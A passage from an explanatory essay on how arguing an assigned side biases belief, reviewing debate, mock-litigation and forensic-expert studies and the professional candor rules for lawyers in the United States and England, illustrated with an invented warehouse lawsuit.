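| Debating | 0.42 | 0.22 (not significant) |

So a shift can last for weeks after writing, although only 52 people were in the writing groups. The shift may fade after a debate, or the study may have been too small to detect what remained. Winning did not increase the shift, and participants who won on both argument and authenticity changed their positions slightly less than the others immediately after the debate.

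Hearing a good opponent can affect people's views more than making their own arguments does. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, had 527 Americans argue for or against their own view on a political issue, most of them with a chatbot that took the other side. People who defended their own view moved further towards the opposite one than those who played devil's advocate (*d* = 0.20). The researchers had expected devil's advocacy to do more to reduce polarization, based on earlier classroom research. But the people defending their own view had to answer a fluent case against it, while the devil's advocates heard a fluent case for what they already believed. The tournament debaters also faced capable opponents, yet the gap between the two sides did not clearly narrow, perhaps because an hour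 of their own and their teammates' speeches offset what they heard.

### Arguing both sides of one question

In *Polarized Speech*, a Carnegie Mellon University article, Kish (2022) quotes Schwardmann as suggesting that avoiding self-persuasion may take "a more collaborative approach to arrive at the truth." Teachers have such a method, called Structured Academic Controversy. Students work in groups of four, with one pair preparing each side. After presenting their cases, the pairs swap sides and argue again. Then they drop the roles and look for a position the whole group can agree on.

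Johnson and colleagues compared a controversy method with ordinary debate and with studying both sides alone. Students in the controversy group reconsidered their positions and changed their attitudes most, and those who studied alone did so least. But more attitude change isn't necessarily an improvement, since Lilly's students changed theirs a great deal by drifting towards whichever side they were given.

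A more useful question is whether people end up closer in opinion. Avery, Levy and Simmons (2014), in *Secondary Students and the Deliberation of Public Issues*, studied school classes that held three of these discussions over six months, on topics such as doctor-assisted suicide and compulsory voting. The variance of opinion in those classes fell from 4.04 to 2.29, while in similar classes without the discussions it rose from 3.55 to 3.85. The students who held the discussions also did better on a test of seeing another point of view. Asked afterwards about school uniforms, they gave more reasons for the position they rejected than the comparison students did.

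The fall in variance is hard to interpret. The reported variance exceeds 2.25, the maximum for answers on a four-point scale, so the figures must combine several answers or include a number for "don't know". If they include "don't know", some of the apparent agreement may come from undecided students forming opinions. Teachers also volunteered for the training, and classes were not randomly assigned to hold the discussions. Where at least 60% of a class already agreed, girls and students who did not speak English at home were especially likely to join the majority, which could reflect good arguments or social pressure.

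The results contrast with the tournaments, where the sides were about as far apart after an hour of hearing both cases as they were before. Students in a structured controversy have to *make* both cases, and by the end they no longer have a side to defend. But Avery and colleagues compared whole classes, so we can't tell from their results whether students still leaned towards the side they had argued first. To find out, a researcher would have to randomize which side each student presented first and compare the two groups after the roles had been dropped.

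## Lawyers, negotiators and hired experts who come to believe their side

A lawyer who talks herself into thinking that her client will win may sincerely but wrongly advise him to turn down a good settlement. A debater who comes to believe her assigned side, for example that free movement hurt Britain, by contrast loses nothing when the round ends. Legal scholars use the term *role-induced bias* for a tilt in judgment towards the side one represents that comes from the role itself and not from having chosen the side.

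### A lawsuit over a motorcycle accident

Economists took up the subject to find out why any lawsuit goes to trial. Trials are expensive, so two parties who expect the same verdict should settle for about that amount and save the fees. An estimated 95% of civil disputes do settle. *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining* (1993), by George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff, Colin Camerer and Linda Babcock, tested whether the rest fail to settle because each side overrates its case.

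Eighty undergraduates and eighty law students read a file from a real Texas lawsuit, in which a motorcyclist demanded $100,000 from a driver who had hit him from behind. Nobody had seen the collision. The driver had been drinking earlier that day, but the motorcyclist may have entered the intersection carelessly, and he seemed to be exaggerating his injuries. The researchers randomly assigned each student to play the plaintiff (the motorcyclist) or the defendant (the driver). They told the students that a judge had read the same file and decided on an award. Each student guessed the judge's award, said what settlement a neutral person would consider fair, and then bargained with a student on the other side.

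*Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) reports that plaintiffs guessed an award $14,527 higher than defendants did and put a fair settlement $17,709 higher. The supposed award was only $30,560. Both sides also remembered more of the arguments that favored them. The law students were no less biased than the undergraduates.

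Pairs whose guesses were far apart settled less often, but that does not show that biased guesses prevent settlements. A combative person might both guess high and bargain hard. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), by the same four researchers, dealt with this problem by changing when people learned their side. Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, a set of lecture slides, lays out the two sequences:

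| Step | Side known from the start | Side known only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learn one's side | Read the file |
| 2 | Read the file | Guess the award and name a fair settlement |
| 3 | Guess the award and name a fair settlement | Learn one's side |
| 4 | Negotiate | Negotiate |

Everyone bargained under the same rules. The defendant started with 10 real dollars, and each dollar stood for $10,000 in the lawsuit. The two parties submitted sealed bids every five minutes and settled at the midpoint if the bids overlapped. If the bids didn't overlap, each party paid $5,000 in legal fees and they bid again. After half an hour without a deal, the judge's award took effect.

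When people knew their side while reading the file, 28% of the pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards. Both groups had the same reasons to bargain hard, so most of the failures came from knowing their side while taking in the evidence, and not from the wish to win alone. Autor reports the researchers' explanation that people find it easier to read a file in a biased way than to revise an unbiased estimate they have already made. The design doesn't show which part of the delay helped, though. Those who learned their side late had read the file without a stake in it, but they had also written down a neutral estimate, which they may have felt bound to keep.

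Because of the fees, inflated forecasts alone probably didn't block many deals. Suppose the plaintiff expects an award of $45,000, the defendant expects one of $25,000, and holding out to the end costs each of them $25,000 in fees. At the start, the plaintiff should accept anything above $20,000, and the defendant should pay anything below $50,000. An immediate deal could suit them both unless the plaintiff's forecast exceeded the defendant's by more than $50,000. Biased forecasts matter more near the end, when the parties have already spent most of the fees. A sense of fairness may matter throughout, because people will give up money to avoid a deal they find insulting. Stark and Milyavsky note that in the 1993 experiment, disagreement about what was fair predicted failure to settle even better than disagreement about the award.

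Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. People who knew their side while reading again settled less often, but the effect was substantially smaller than in the original. A Bayesian analysis, which calculates how far new data should shift confidence between competing models, moved most of the confidence to the model with no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still call the replication a success and attribute the Bayesian result to the smaller effect. This is defensible if the alternative model assumed an effect as large as the original, since a small real effect can fit a model of no effect better than a model of a large one. But the replication leaves the evidence that it matters when people learn their side much weaker than the original figures suggest.

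They also found that a one-sided weighing of the legal arguments accounted for the whole effect on settlement. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, had likewise concluded that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively. Some caution is warranted because people in the original experiment rated the importance of sixteen arguments only after negotiating. By then, a plaintiff who had just failed to get a deal had a new reason to rate her own arguments highly.

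### Writing down the weaknesses

If people neglect the arguments against their side, making them look for those arguments should help. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, tested this with 98 business students and the same motorcycle file. All the students knew their side from the start. Half of the pairs read a short warning that disputants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and then listed the weaknesses in theirs.

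Nine of the 26 ordinary pairs failed to settle, compared with one of the 23 pairs who had done the exercise. The gap between the two sides' forecasts was $21,783 in the ordinary pairs and $4,676 in the pairs who had done the exercise. In an earlier experiment, the same researchers only told people about the bias, and this changed neither their forecasts nor their settlements. These people expected the bias in their opponent but thought they were immune.

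Stark and Milyavsky used an updated version of the file with 468 students from twelve American law schools, who played the parties' lawyers instead of the parties themselves. The award was now $45,840, and the most accurate guesses won gift cards worth up to $100. The researchers also reworded the fairness question to ask what the student herself would consider a fair settlement, whatever the judge might do.

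| Plaintiff's lawyers' average minus defendant's lawyers' average | No exercise | Wrote down weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Guess at the judge's award | $8,172 | -$3,065 |
| Fair settlement | $16,351 | $15,684 |

The exercise seems to have removed the bias in predictions but not the bias about fairness. The evidence that it removed the bias in predictions is weak. Without the exercise, the gap in predictions was only marginally significant, and judging by the published standard errors, the change from $8,172 to -$3,065 also falls just short of significance. The bias about fairness is much clearer, but harder to interpret. The students could win a prize for predicting the award accurately, but their views of what was fair could not be checked against a right answer, so a student playing the plaintiff's lawyer may have given the figure that she would argue for.

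Stark and Milyavsky also gave the students a questionnaire on the need for cognitive closure, meaning how strongly a person prefers a definite answer to an ambiguous one. The two sides' valuations of the case were further apart among students who scored higher. The gap was about $3,000 among students one standard deviation below the average score, about $9,000 among those with average scores, and about $15,000 among those one standard deviation above. The need for closure can't be assigned at random, so some related trait may be responsible.

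### Law students as advocates

Moot court, in which law students argue an invented appeal before mock judges, is closer to real advocacy than playing a litigant in a half-hour negotiation. Eigen and Listokin (2012), in *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype, and Should They?*, surveyed students at four American law schools after they had competed in moot court. The students overwhelmingly thought that the law favored the side they had represented. The overconfident students also argued worse, according to their legal writing instructors.

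At three of the four schools, the assignment of sides was random as far as Eigen and Listokin could tell. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, points out that the students Eigen and Listokin studied had put in a median of more than thirty hours by the time they answered. He wanted to know whether the bias needs that much time to develop. This matters because lawyers often have to forecast the outcome in the first hour of a case.

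His data came from an exercise he ran with 391 students over six semesters of a corporate law course. Groups of three staged a Supreme Court argument in *U.S. v. Newman*, a case about two fund managers who had traded on inside information that reached them through a chain of acquaintances. One student argued for the government, one argued for Newman, and one played a justice. In most semesters, students learned their roles in class, read about the case for 15 to 30 minutes and argued it for ten. Afterward, the students predicted the winner in an anonymous survey.

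Half of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with a fifth of those who had argued for Newman, a gap of 30 points with a margin of error of 11. The students who had played justices were in between, at 40%. The gap was about as large in the semester when students had received their roles five days earlier and read a much longer extract, so extra time did not obviously make the bias worse. But Spamann did not assign the extra time at random, and only 51 advocates had it.

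Spamann also asked the students how certain they were, which is useful because a yes-or-no forecast can exaggerate a shift, as Lilly's classroom polls may have done. Their stated probabilities showed a similar pattern, though less precisely. He adds that a 30-point gap could arise even if 70% of the students had no bias.

In the last two semesters, half of the surveys opened with a reminder that students had been playing an advocate and should now answer "as a neutral, sober observer". The gap was 26 points among those who saw the reminder and 31 among those who did not. Spamann concludes that it did not meaningfully reduce the bias. But only 51 advocates saw it, so their gap has a margin of error of 26 points, and the reminder could have had no effect or removed most of the bias. A better reason to doubt such reminders is that warnings failed in the mock-lawsuit research.

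The students made their forecasts after arguing, whereas a real lawyer makes her first forecasts beforehand. Spamann suspects that arguing distorted how the students saw the case. If he is right, his result is less relevant to a first meeting with a client and more relevant to a lawyer deciding whether to appeal.

Christoph Engel and Andreas Glöckner (2013) asked lay people to sketch the pleadings in a criminal case as an intern for either the prosecutor or the defense, then offered them 100 euros for accurately predicting the court's ruling. Stark and Milyavsky report that the money did not reduce participants' bias towards their assigned side. Spamann notes another of the study's findings, that people still leaned towards their old side when they no longer had a case to win, much as debaters did on the second day of a tournament. This fits coherence-based reasoning, in which someone faced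 with conflicting evidence settles on a story, then gives more weight to the evidence that fits it and less to the rest. The new weights remain even after she gives up the role.

### A side without any arguing

*The automatic influence of advocacy on lawyers and novices* (Melnikoff and Strohminger, 2020) reports ten experiments, with 3,104 people in total, that used a very simple form of advocacy. In the first, people read about Harrison, a finance chief on trial for embezzling $1.5 million, and learned for certain whether he had done it. They were then randomly assigned to be his prosecutor or defender in a computer game, with a $10 bonus for each of the five best players on either side. Defenders only had to press the space bar when the word "guilty" appeared under Harrison's photograph. Prosecutors did the same for "innocent".

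The researchers also described ten other things that Harrison had done, five good and five bad, and asked whether each reflected his true self.

| Actions that people attributed to Harrison's true self | Defenders | Prosecutors |
|---|---|---|
| Good actions, such as returning extra change | 77% | 48% |
| Bad actions, such as stealing an unlocked bike | 33% | 69% |

People have no reason to search for arguments in a game about pressing a key, so biased argument search can hardly explain this result. Having a side was enough to change how people saw the man. In a later experiment, the researchers measured opinions before any advocacy took place and found that those opinions had shifted too. Similarly, Greenwald's students read arguments more generously once they expected to defend them.

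The idea of a person's "true self" is vague, and people lose nothing by shading an answer about it. Melnikoff and Strohminger therefore also asked about guilt and punishment, and in some experiments paid people for accuracy. The bias still appeared. It also appeared among practicing lawyers, whom a survey company had found through public employment records (Melnikoff, 2020, *Reporting Summary*). The lawyers read about a chemical company that was suing a former employee over trade secrets, and imagined that one side or the other had retained them. In one of the two experiments with lawyers, those who correctly guessed whether the man had stolen the secrets entered a lottery for $200. The lawyers showed the bias even though none of them had a client in the case, and a few minutes of imagining is a weak substitute for being hired.

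Melnikoff and Strohminger conclude that the bias is automatic and that advocates cannot control it. Their results suggest only that people can't remove it by trying to be accurate. Other methods may work, since the business students who wrote down the weaknesses in their own case nearly closed the gap in their forecasts. Lawyers who want a sober view of a case may need to look for weaknesses in their own side, because resolving to be objective does not seem to help.

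### Practicing lawyers and hired experts

Jane Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues (2010) asked 481 American lawyers each to name a minimum goal for a real case heading for trial and give the probability of reaching it or doing better. The outcomes showed that the lawyers were overconfident. The researchers had asked some of them to think of reasons they might fall short, but this did not improve their forecasts. The researchers suspected that lawyers with a real stake in the outcome are harder to correct than students with a simulated one.

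The study compares forecasts with results, so it can show that lawyers were wrong and not merely that two sides disagreed, but it cannot show that representing a client caused the error. Lawyers choose many of their cases, and a lawyer who judges cases accurately on average will still tend to accept the ones she overrates and decline the ones she underrates. The results of her accepted cases would then tend to fall short of her forecasts even if taking a side had no effect on her judgment. Stark and Milyavsky also point out that a "minimum goal" could be a forecast, an idea of what would be fair, or some of each.

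Such overconfidence could be expensive. Randall Kiser and colleagues (2008), whose work Stark and Milyavsky describe, examined about 2,000 civil trials in California. Plaintiffs had rejected an offer better than the trial result in 61% of cases, and defendants had done so in 24%. The average mistake cost a plaintiff $43,100 and a defendant $1,140,000. Lawyers with more experience, or from higher-ranked law schools, did no better.

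Those percentages are weaker evidence of bias than they appear to be. Suppose a defendant offers $50,000, the plaintiff demands $100,000, and the case goes to trial. Any verdict under $50,000 makes the plaintiff's refusal a mistake, and any verdict over $100,000 makes the defendant's refusal one. Because verdicts are hard to predict, even perfectly calibrated parties would often be wrong by this measure. The sample also leaves out everyone who accepted a reasonable offer, and clients, not lawyers, make the final decision on settling. But a calibrated lawyer would not advise clients to take gambles that lose money on average, and the defendants' rare but enormous mistakes are at least consistent with such advice.

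Babcock and Loewenstein found a similar bias about fairness when they surveyed negotiators for teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Each side had to say which other school districts were comparable to its own, since salaries there would serve as a benchmark. Autor cautions that negotiators may choose their comparisons for tactical reasons without believing in them, and that they were not randomly assigned to the union or the board.

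Courts expect expert witnesses, unlike lawyers, to be impartial, whoever pays them. Researchers call a lean towards the paying side *adversarial allegiance*. In real trials, this is hard to distinguish from lawyers choosing experts who already agree with them. To separate the two, Daniel Murrie and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders' files, and deceived them about which side they were working for. Some believed it was the prosecution, and others the defense. The experts used two standard tools for estimating the risk of further crimes, and those who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher risk scores.

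These experts' task was to apply a scoring manual, not to argue a side, so the client's identity should have made no difference. But their scores don't show what they believed. Some may have seen the offender as more dangerous because of who was paying, while others may have adjusted a borderline score to please a client who might hire them again. Only the second group would have lacked candor, but the two would look the same in court.

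The studies in this field differ in whether they can blame the role for the bias:

| Study | Participants | Did chance decide the side? | Judgment | Gap between sides (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining* | 160 students as litigants | Yes | Judge's award | 0.42 |
| | | | Fair settlement | 0.53 |
| Stark and Milyavsky | 232 law students who did no exercise | Yes | Judge's award | 0.24 |
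| | | | Fair settlement | 0.49 |
| Spamann | 391 law students | Yes | Who will win | About 0.8 |
| Melnikoff and Strohminger, first experiment | 386 people online | Yes | Defendant's true self | About 0.9 |
| Murrie and colleagues | 108 forensic experts | Yes | Risk of further crimes | Up to 0.85 |
| Eigen and Listokin | Moot-court students | Apparently, at three of four schools | Which side the law favors | |
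| Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues | 481 lawyers | No | Reaching their own goal | |

Spamann's figure assumes that each yes-or-no forecast reflects an underlying judgment that is normally distributed across students, and the figure for Melnikoff and Strohminger comes from their test statistics. The effect on debaters' factual beliefs was 0.26, close to the bottom of this range. The effect was also at the bottom for students who could win a prize for guessing the motorcycle award accurately. The prize may not be the reason, since Engel and Glöckner offered 100 euros for accuracy and found a larger bias. The type of question may matter more. Students could estimate the motorcycle award from medical bills and lost wages, whereas Spamann's students had to judge an open question of law.

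### Whether believing a case helps to win it

Two studies bear on the theory that self-deception makes advocates more convincing, but they measured different things, so their results conflict less directly than they seem to. Eigen and Listokin found that overconfident students argued worse, which seems to contradict the theory. Schwardmann and colleagues found that debaters scored slightly higher when their beliefs fitted their side, which seems to support it.

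| | Moot court | Debating tournaments |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Median of more than 30 hours | 15 minutes |
| Belief | How strongly the law favors one's side | Facts, the side's chances in other rooms, and donations |
| When measured | After the competition | Before the speeches |
| Who judged performance | Legal writing instructors | Tournament adjudicators |

A moot-court student who never notices the strongest precedent against him will think his side has an excellent case, and his instructor will mark him down for failing to deal with the precedent. His confidence and his poor mark both come from not understanding the other side, so the confidence did not cause the mark. Random assignment determined which side each student argued but not how overconfident he became, so the students who became overconfident may have been weaker advocates to begin with. The survey also came after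 the competition, when the experience of arguing could already have affected students' opinions of the case.

The tournament comparison is closer to an experiment, because a lottery decided whether debaters' existing opinions matched their side. But it may show only that people speak better for a side they *already* agree with. The two findings could therefore both be true, since debaters may benefit from drawing a side they agree with, while being persuaded by whichever side they draw may be a sign of poor preparation.

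The skills that judges reward could differ as well. An opponent with thirty hours to prepare has time to find every weakness in an argument, so an advocate who has already looked for them herself has an advantage. After a quarter of an hour, nobody has found many, and a fluent, assured speech may be more persuasive. In Schwardmann and van der Weele's interviews, where confidence did persuade people, each contestant spoke a single sentence and the interviewer had almost nothing else to go on, whereas an appeal court has written briefs from both sides.

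A direct test of whether belief helps advocates persuade would have to change their beliefs without changing their ability. Asking them to write down the weaknesses of their own case is a promising way to do this. In a moot-court competition, a randomly chosen half of the students could do the exercise after preparing but before arguing, and instructors who did not know which students had done it could mark everyone. If belief helps, the students who did the exercise should become more realistic about their case and less persuasive. However, they might argue better, because the exercise also shows them what the other side will say. To separate these effects, researchers could give everyone the same list of objections and ask only half of the students to say how serious each one is.

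## What lawyers may and may not say for a client

A lawyer has to argue her client's case whether or not she believes it, and she often knows things that would help the other side. Professional rules determine much of what she may say and what she must reveal. In the United States, these rules are usually based on the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which the American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary association of lawyers, writes and revises. The Model Rules are binding only where a state has adopted them, and most states have adopted modified versions. The drafters expect a lawyer to assert her client's position zealously as an advocate, deal honestly with others as a negotiator, and give the client an informed view of the case as an adviser, and they acknowledge that these duties conflict.

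### A dispute over ruined wood

An invented lawsuit shows where the conflicts come. Brandt, who makes violins, kept $60,000 worth of maple in a warehouse belonging to Northgate Storage. Rain came through the roof in a storm and ruined it. His contract limits Northgate's liability to $1,000, but he is suing for the full value because, he alleges, the company knew the roof was unsafe. Reyes is Northgate's lawyer, and she has four problems:

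- She thinks Northgate ought to pay.
- The state's highest court once ruled that a storage company can't rely on a liability limit if it knew of a danger to the goods and gave no warning. Brandt's lawyer has missed this ruling.
- Cole, Northgate's desk clerk, has told Reyes privately that a customer reported water dripping from the roof two weeks before the storm. He plans to testify that nobody did.
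- The customer, Edith Lowe, will testify for Brandt. She is telling the truth, but she is nervous and muddles her dates.

### Arguing a case she thinks should lose

Reyes may take the case. Under Rule 1.2(b), reprinted in the Colorado Supreme Court's *Agenda* (2026) for a committee meeting, representing a client is not an endorsement of the client's views or activities. In 2025, however, President Trump issued orders against several large law firms, partly because of the clients and causes they had represented. Federal trial judges struck down four of the orders that year. According to the ABA Journal's *ABA House adopts policy on law firm intimidation, immigration issues* (2025), the association's House of Delegates passed a resolution opposing government punishment of lawyers for representing clients it disfavors.

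She also needs a reasonable argument. Rule 3.1 forbids frivolous claims and defenses, but under a comment in the ABA's *2018 Model Rules of Professional Conduct 3.1* (2018), a position is not frivolous merely because the lawyer expects it to lose. Reyes can deny that Northgate knew its roof was unsafe, because one report of a drip arguably does not amount to knowing that. If Brandt had alleged that a customer reported a leak on a particular day, Reyes could not honestly deny it. A criminal defense lawyer has more freedom, because she may make the prosecution prove every element of a charge even when she knows the charge is true.

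At trial, Reyes may argue that the evidence does not show Northgate knew the roof was unsafe, but she may not tell the jury that she personally believes this. Rule 3.4(e) bars lawyers from giving their own opinion on the justness of a cause, the credibility of a witness or anyone's guilt or liability. If lawyers could vouch for their clients, the lawyers' reputations would become a kind of evidence. Jurors would also draw conclusions about a client whose lawyer did not vouch for them.

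When a lawyer advises a client in private, Rule 2.1 requires her to be candid and allows her to raise moral considerations as well as legal ones. Reyes must tell Northgate that it will probably lose, and she may add that it ought to pay. But the rule only requires her to report her opinion honestly, so it can't protect Northgate from a lawyer who has come to overrate its chances, as students did in the mock lawsuits.

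A comment proposed in 2026, included in the Colorado Supreme Court committee's papers, would tell lawyers to inform current clients promptly of material errors the lawyers have made. Lawyers could not stay silent to avoid embarrassment, discipline or a lawsuit.

### The precedent the other side missed

Reyes has to tell the judge about the ruling that Brandt's lawyer overlooked. Rule 3.3(a)(2) requires a lawyer to disclose legal authority that she knows is directly adverse to her client if it comes from the controlling jurisdiction and the other side has not cited it. She would not have to disclose a similar ruling from a neighboring state, however persuasive. Once she has cited the ruling, she can argue that Northgate's case is different or that the court should overrule it.

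Northgate has to pay for research that helps Brandt because, as the ABA explains, legal argument is a discussion meant to find the legal premises that properly apply to the case. There is also a practical reason to treat law differently from facts. If the judge gets the law wrong, the mistake may affect other people who store goods in that state, whereas a mistake about what Mrs. Lowe said to a clerk mainly affects Brandt and Northgate.

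Reyes also may not misstate the law, for instance by citing a case that does not exist. Lawyers have recently done this by relying on AI tools that invented cases. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amended Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026) would revise six rules to address lawyers' use of AI, including the state's rule on candor to courts.

### False statements and false testimony

Suppose that at an early hearing, before she spoke to Cole, Reyes told the judge that no customer had complained about the roof. She believed this at the time but now knows it was false. Rule 3.3(a)(1) requires her to correct a false statement of material fact that she has made to a court. This duty overrides confidentiality, so she must correct the statement even though she learned the truth from her client's employee.

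States can adopt a different rule. Under the D.C. Bar's version, a lawyer must correct her earlier statement unless doing so would reveal information that the confidentiality rule protects. In D.C., Reyes might therefore be unable to correct a false impression she had given the judge.

The rule forbids only *knowing* falsehoods, which matters for self-persuasion. It would cover the cynical press officer at the chemical firm but not the zealous one. If Reyes had talked herself into believing that nobody complained, she could repeat it to the judge without breaking this part of the rule. Her belief would not fully protect her, though, because a lawyer who states a fact on her own knowledge must have made a reasonably diligent inquiry. Under the ABA's comments, knowledge can also be inferred from the circumstances, and a lawyer may not ignore an obvious falsehood.

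John Eastman, who advised Donald Trump on how to overturn the 2020 election result, maintained that he had acted in good faith. Judges in California's State Bar Court found that he had not. According to the State Bar of California's *Attorney John Eastman Disbarred by the California Supreme Court*, he was found culpable on 10 of 11 charges in 2024 and lost his appeal in July 2025. The state's highest court then disbarred him for "egregious and deceitful conduct".

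Reyes's duties depend on whether Cole has testified yet, and *Lawyers' Duty of Candor and the Problem of False Testimony* (2016) organizes its discussion around that distinction. Before he testifies, she should try to persuade Northgate that the jury must not hear the false story. If that fails, she may still call Cole to explain how the warehouse works, but she may not ask him anything that would bring out the lie.

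If Cole lies anyway, perhaps when Brandt's lawyer questions him, the ABA's comments set out what Reyes has to do:

1. She speaks to her client in confidence, explains her duty to the court and asks for help in correcting the testimony.
2. If the client refuses, she considers withdrawing from the case, provided the court allows it and her departure would undo the harm.
3. If it would not, she tells the judge as much as is necessary, even if the information is confidential.

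The duty lasts until the case is over, including any appeal. If the lawyer discloses the lie, Northgate may lose the case and Cole could face a perjury charge. The drafters still required disclosure because a client who knew his lawyer had to keep quiet could make her a party to fraud by refusing to correct the lie.

All this applies only if Reyes *knows* that Cole's story is false. If she only has good reason to think so, she may either refuse to let him tell it or put him on the stand. If the witness is a criminal defendant, she must let him testify unless she knows that he will lie. Some courts require the lawyer to let a defendant tell the jury his story in his own words even when she knows he will lie.

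These distinctions give lawyers a reason not to find out too much. If Reyes had never asked Cole about complaints, she could have called him as a witness in good conscience, and the jury would have heard the same lie.

### Facts that hurt the client

Reyes may not tell Brandt's lawyer that Mrs. Lowe's account is true. Rule 1.6 forbids a lawyer to reveal any information relating to the representation, whoever it came from, without the client's consent or some other authority. If Brandt's lawyer formally asks Northgate before trial to list all complaints about the roof, the company must answer truthfully, but it does not have to volunteer the list.

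Samuel Williston, a Harvard law professor, described in his memoir *Life and Law* (1940) how uncomfortable it can be to stay silent for a client. He was defending a client in a financial dispute and had a letter in his file that the other side had never asked to see. The judge, explaining why Williston's client had won, relied on a supposed fact that the letter showed to be false. Williston said nothing. Today's rules would still allow this, because he had neither made a false statement nor offered false evidence.

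In *Spaulding v. Zimmerman* (1962), the defendants' doctor examined a young man injured in a car crash and found a dangerous swelling of his aorta that he and his own doctors didn't know about. The defense lawyers settled the case without telling him. The Minnesota Supreme Court let him reopen the settlement, but did not think the lawyers had been ethically obliged to tell him.

Rule 1.6 now permits disclosure to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury. If an engineer told Reyes that Northgate's roof was about to fall on its customers, she could warn them without the company's consent, though the rule doesn't require her to. Other exceptions cover court orders, a lawyer's defense of her own conduct, and frauds in which the client uses the lawyer's services. None of the exceptions applies to a leaking roof that has already done its damage.

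Reyes may not lie to Brandt's lawyer either. Rule 4.1 forbids false statements of material fact or law to third persons, so she can't claim in settlement talks that no customer ever complained. But she can say that Northgate won't pay more than $20,000 even when it has authorized her to offer $40,000, because under a comment to the rule, negotiators don't ordinarily take such statements as statements of material fact.

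Rule 4.1 also requires a lawyer to reveal a material fact when necessary to avoid assisting a client's crime or fraud, unless Rule 1.6 prohibits the disclosure. Confidentiality therefore usually overrides any duty to inform an opponent or a stranger, although it gives way to the duty of candor to a judge.

Lawyers caught between the two sometimes have to withdraw. *Client insists on lying in loan application?* (Hudson, 2026) describes a new ABA ethics opinion that points to "noisy withdrawal" when a client is about to commit fraud. If Northgate planned to deceive a bank with papers that Reyes had prepared, she could quit and tell the bank that she no longer stood by them, without explaining why. Lawyers usually reveal less when they withdraw from a court case. The New Hampshire Bar Association's *Updated guidance on disclosure of information in motions to withdraw* describes an earlier ABA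 opinion, under which a lawyer's request to withdraw should at first cite only "professional considerations" or something equally vague.

The freedom to leave out bad facts depends on having an opponent. Suppose Reyes wants an emergency order to stop Brandt from throwing the wood away before her expert can inspect it, and the judge hears her without Brandt present. Under Rule 3.3(d), she must disclose every material fact that the judge needs for an informed decision, including facts that hurt Northgate, because nobody else is there to mention them.

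Prosecutors have to disclose more than other lawyers even when there is an opponent. Rule 3.8(d) requires them to give the defense any evidence they know of that tends to negate guilt or reduce the seriousness of the offense. Law360's *ABA To Assess Aggressive BigLaw Campus Recruitment* reports that the American Bar Association's House of Delegates clarified its rules on prosecutors and client confidentiality in August 2026. The proposals in the Colorado Supreme Court committee's papers would require prosecutors to hand over such evidence as soon as reasonably practicable, in time for a defendant to use it in deciding whether to plead guilty. They would also clarify that a bad online review does not entitle a lawyer to reveal the client's secrets in reply.

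Lawyers' permission to be one-sided does not extend to their own affairs. *Candor in Context* notes that lawyers who represent themselves owe the court the same candor as those who appear for a client, and that they can face discipline for lying as a witness. Lawyers can even face discipline for fraud in an unrelated business. Whether lawyers acting outside their role are more or less honest than other people is a separate, empirical question.

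### The same case in London

In England and Wales, Brandt and Northgate would probably have barristers, who specialize in arguing cases in court. The Bar Standards Board's Handbook, which governs them, puts the duty to the court above the duty to the client, much as the Model Rules do. But several of the details differ:

| Situation | ABA Model Rules | Barristers in England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
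| The lawyer thinks the client is wrong | She may take the case or decline it | A self-employed barrister must normally take it |
| False statements to the court | She may not make them knowingly | She may not mislead the court knowingly or recklessly |
| Law that hurts the client | She must cite directly adverse authority from the controlling jurisdiction if the opponent has not | She must take reasonable steps to put all relevant decisions and legislation before the court |
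| The client refuses to correct false evidence | She must tell the court if nothing less will repair the harm | She must stop acting, but may not tell the court why |
| Questions suggesting something untrue to a witness | She may not allude to matters that admissible evidence will not support | She may not suggest facts that she knows, or has instructions, are untrue or misleading |

A barrister in Reyes's position would thus have to find and cite more law, but if Northgate refused to let her correct Cole's lie, she would withdraw without revealing it. This protects the client better but leaves the court less informed. The judge may guess that something is wrong when a barrister withdraws suddenly, but the client can hire another and tell the new one less.

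The duty to accept a case is called the *cab-rank rule*, after the way the taxi at the front of the line takes the next passenger. Barristers may not refuse a client because of his character or reputation, or because they think he is in the wrong. They can refuse for other reasons, such as a conflict of interest, lack of time or an inadequate fee, and critics complain that such reasons are easy to find. The rule doesn't bind solicitors, the lawyers who deal with clients directly and do most work outside court.

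A barrister under this rule is nearly in the position of a debater who draws her side by lot. Her appearance for Northgate is little evidence of her views, since she would have had to appear for Brandt if he had asked first. Reyes, by contrast, could have turned Northgate down. Under Rule 1.2(b), the public is still supposed to read nothing into her choice, which is harder to justify when a lawyer has spent twenty years choosing the same kind of client.

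The English High Court also dealt with invented precedents in *Ayinde v Haringey*, decided in June 2025. A barrister had cited five of them in a housing dispute. The judges thought her conduct serious enough to justify contempt proceedings but referred her to her regulator instead. They warned that lawyers who fail to check research done with AI risk severe penalties.

### Whether advocacy is lying

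When Reyes stands up in court and argues that Northgate should pay no more than $1,000, she is arguing for something she thinks is wrong. The usual defense of her honesty goes like this:

1. To lie is to assert something that one believes to be false.
2. When a lawyer argues for a client, everyone understands that she is not asserting her own belief.
3. Therefore a lawyer who argues for a conclusion she rejects is not lying.

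Samuel Johnson said something similar in 1768, when James Boswell, then a young advocate, asked him whether practising law might damage a person's honesty. Boswell worried about showing warmth he did not feel and seeming to hold opinions he did not hold. According to Boswell's *Life of Johnson* (1791), Johnson replied that "everybody knows you are paid for affecting warmth for your client", so it was not really dissimulation.

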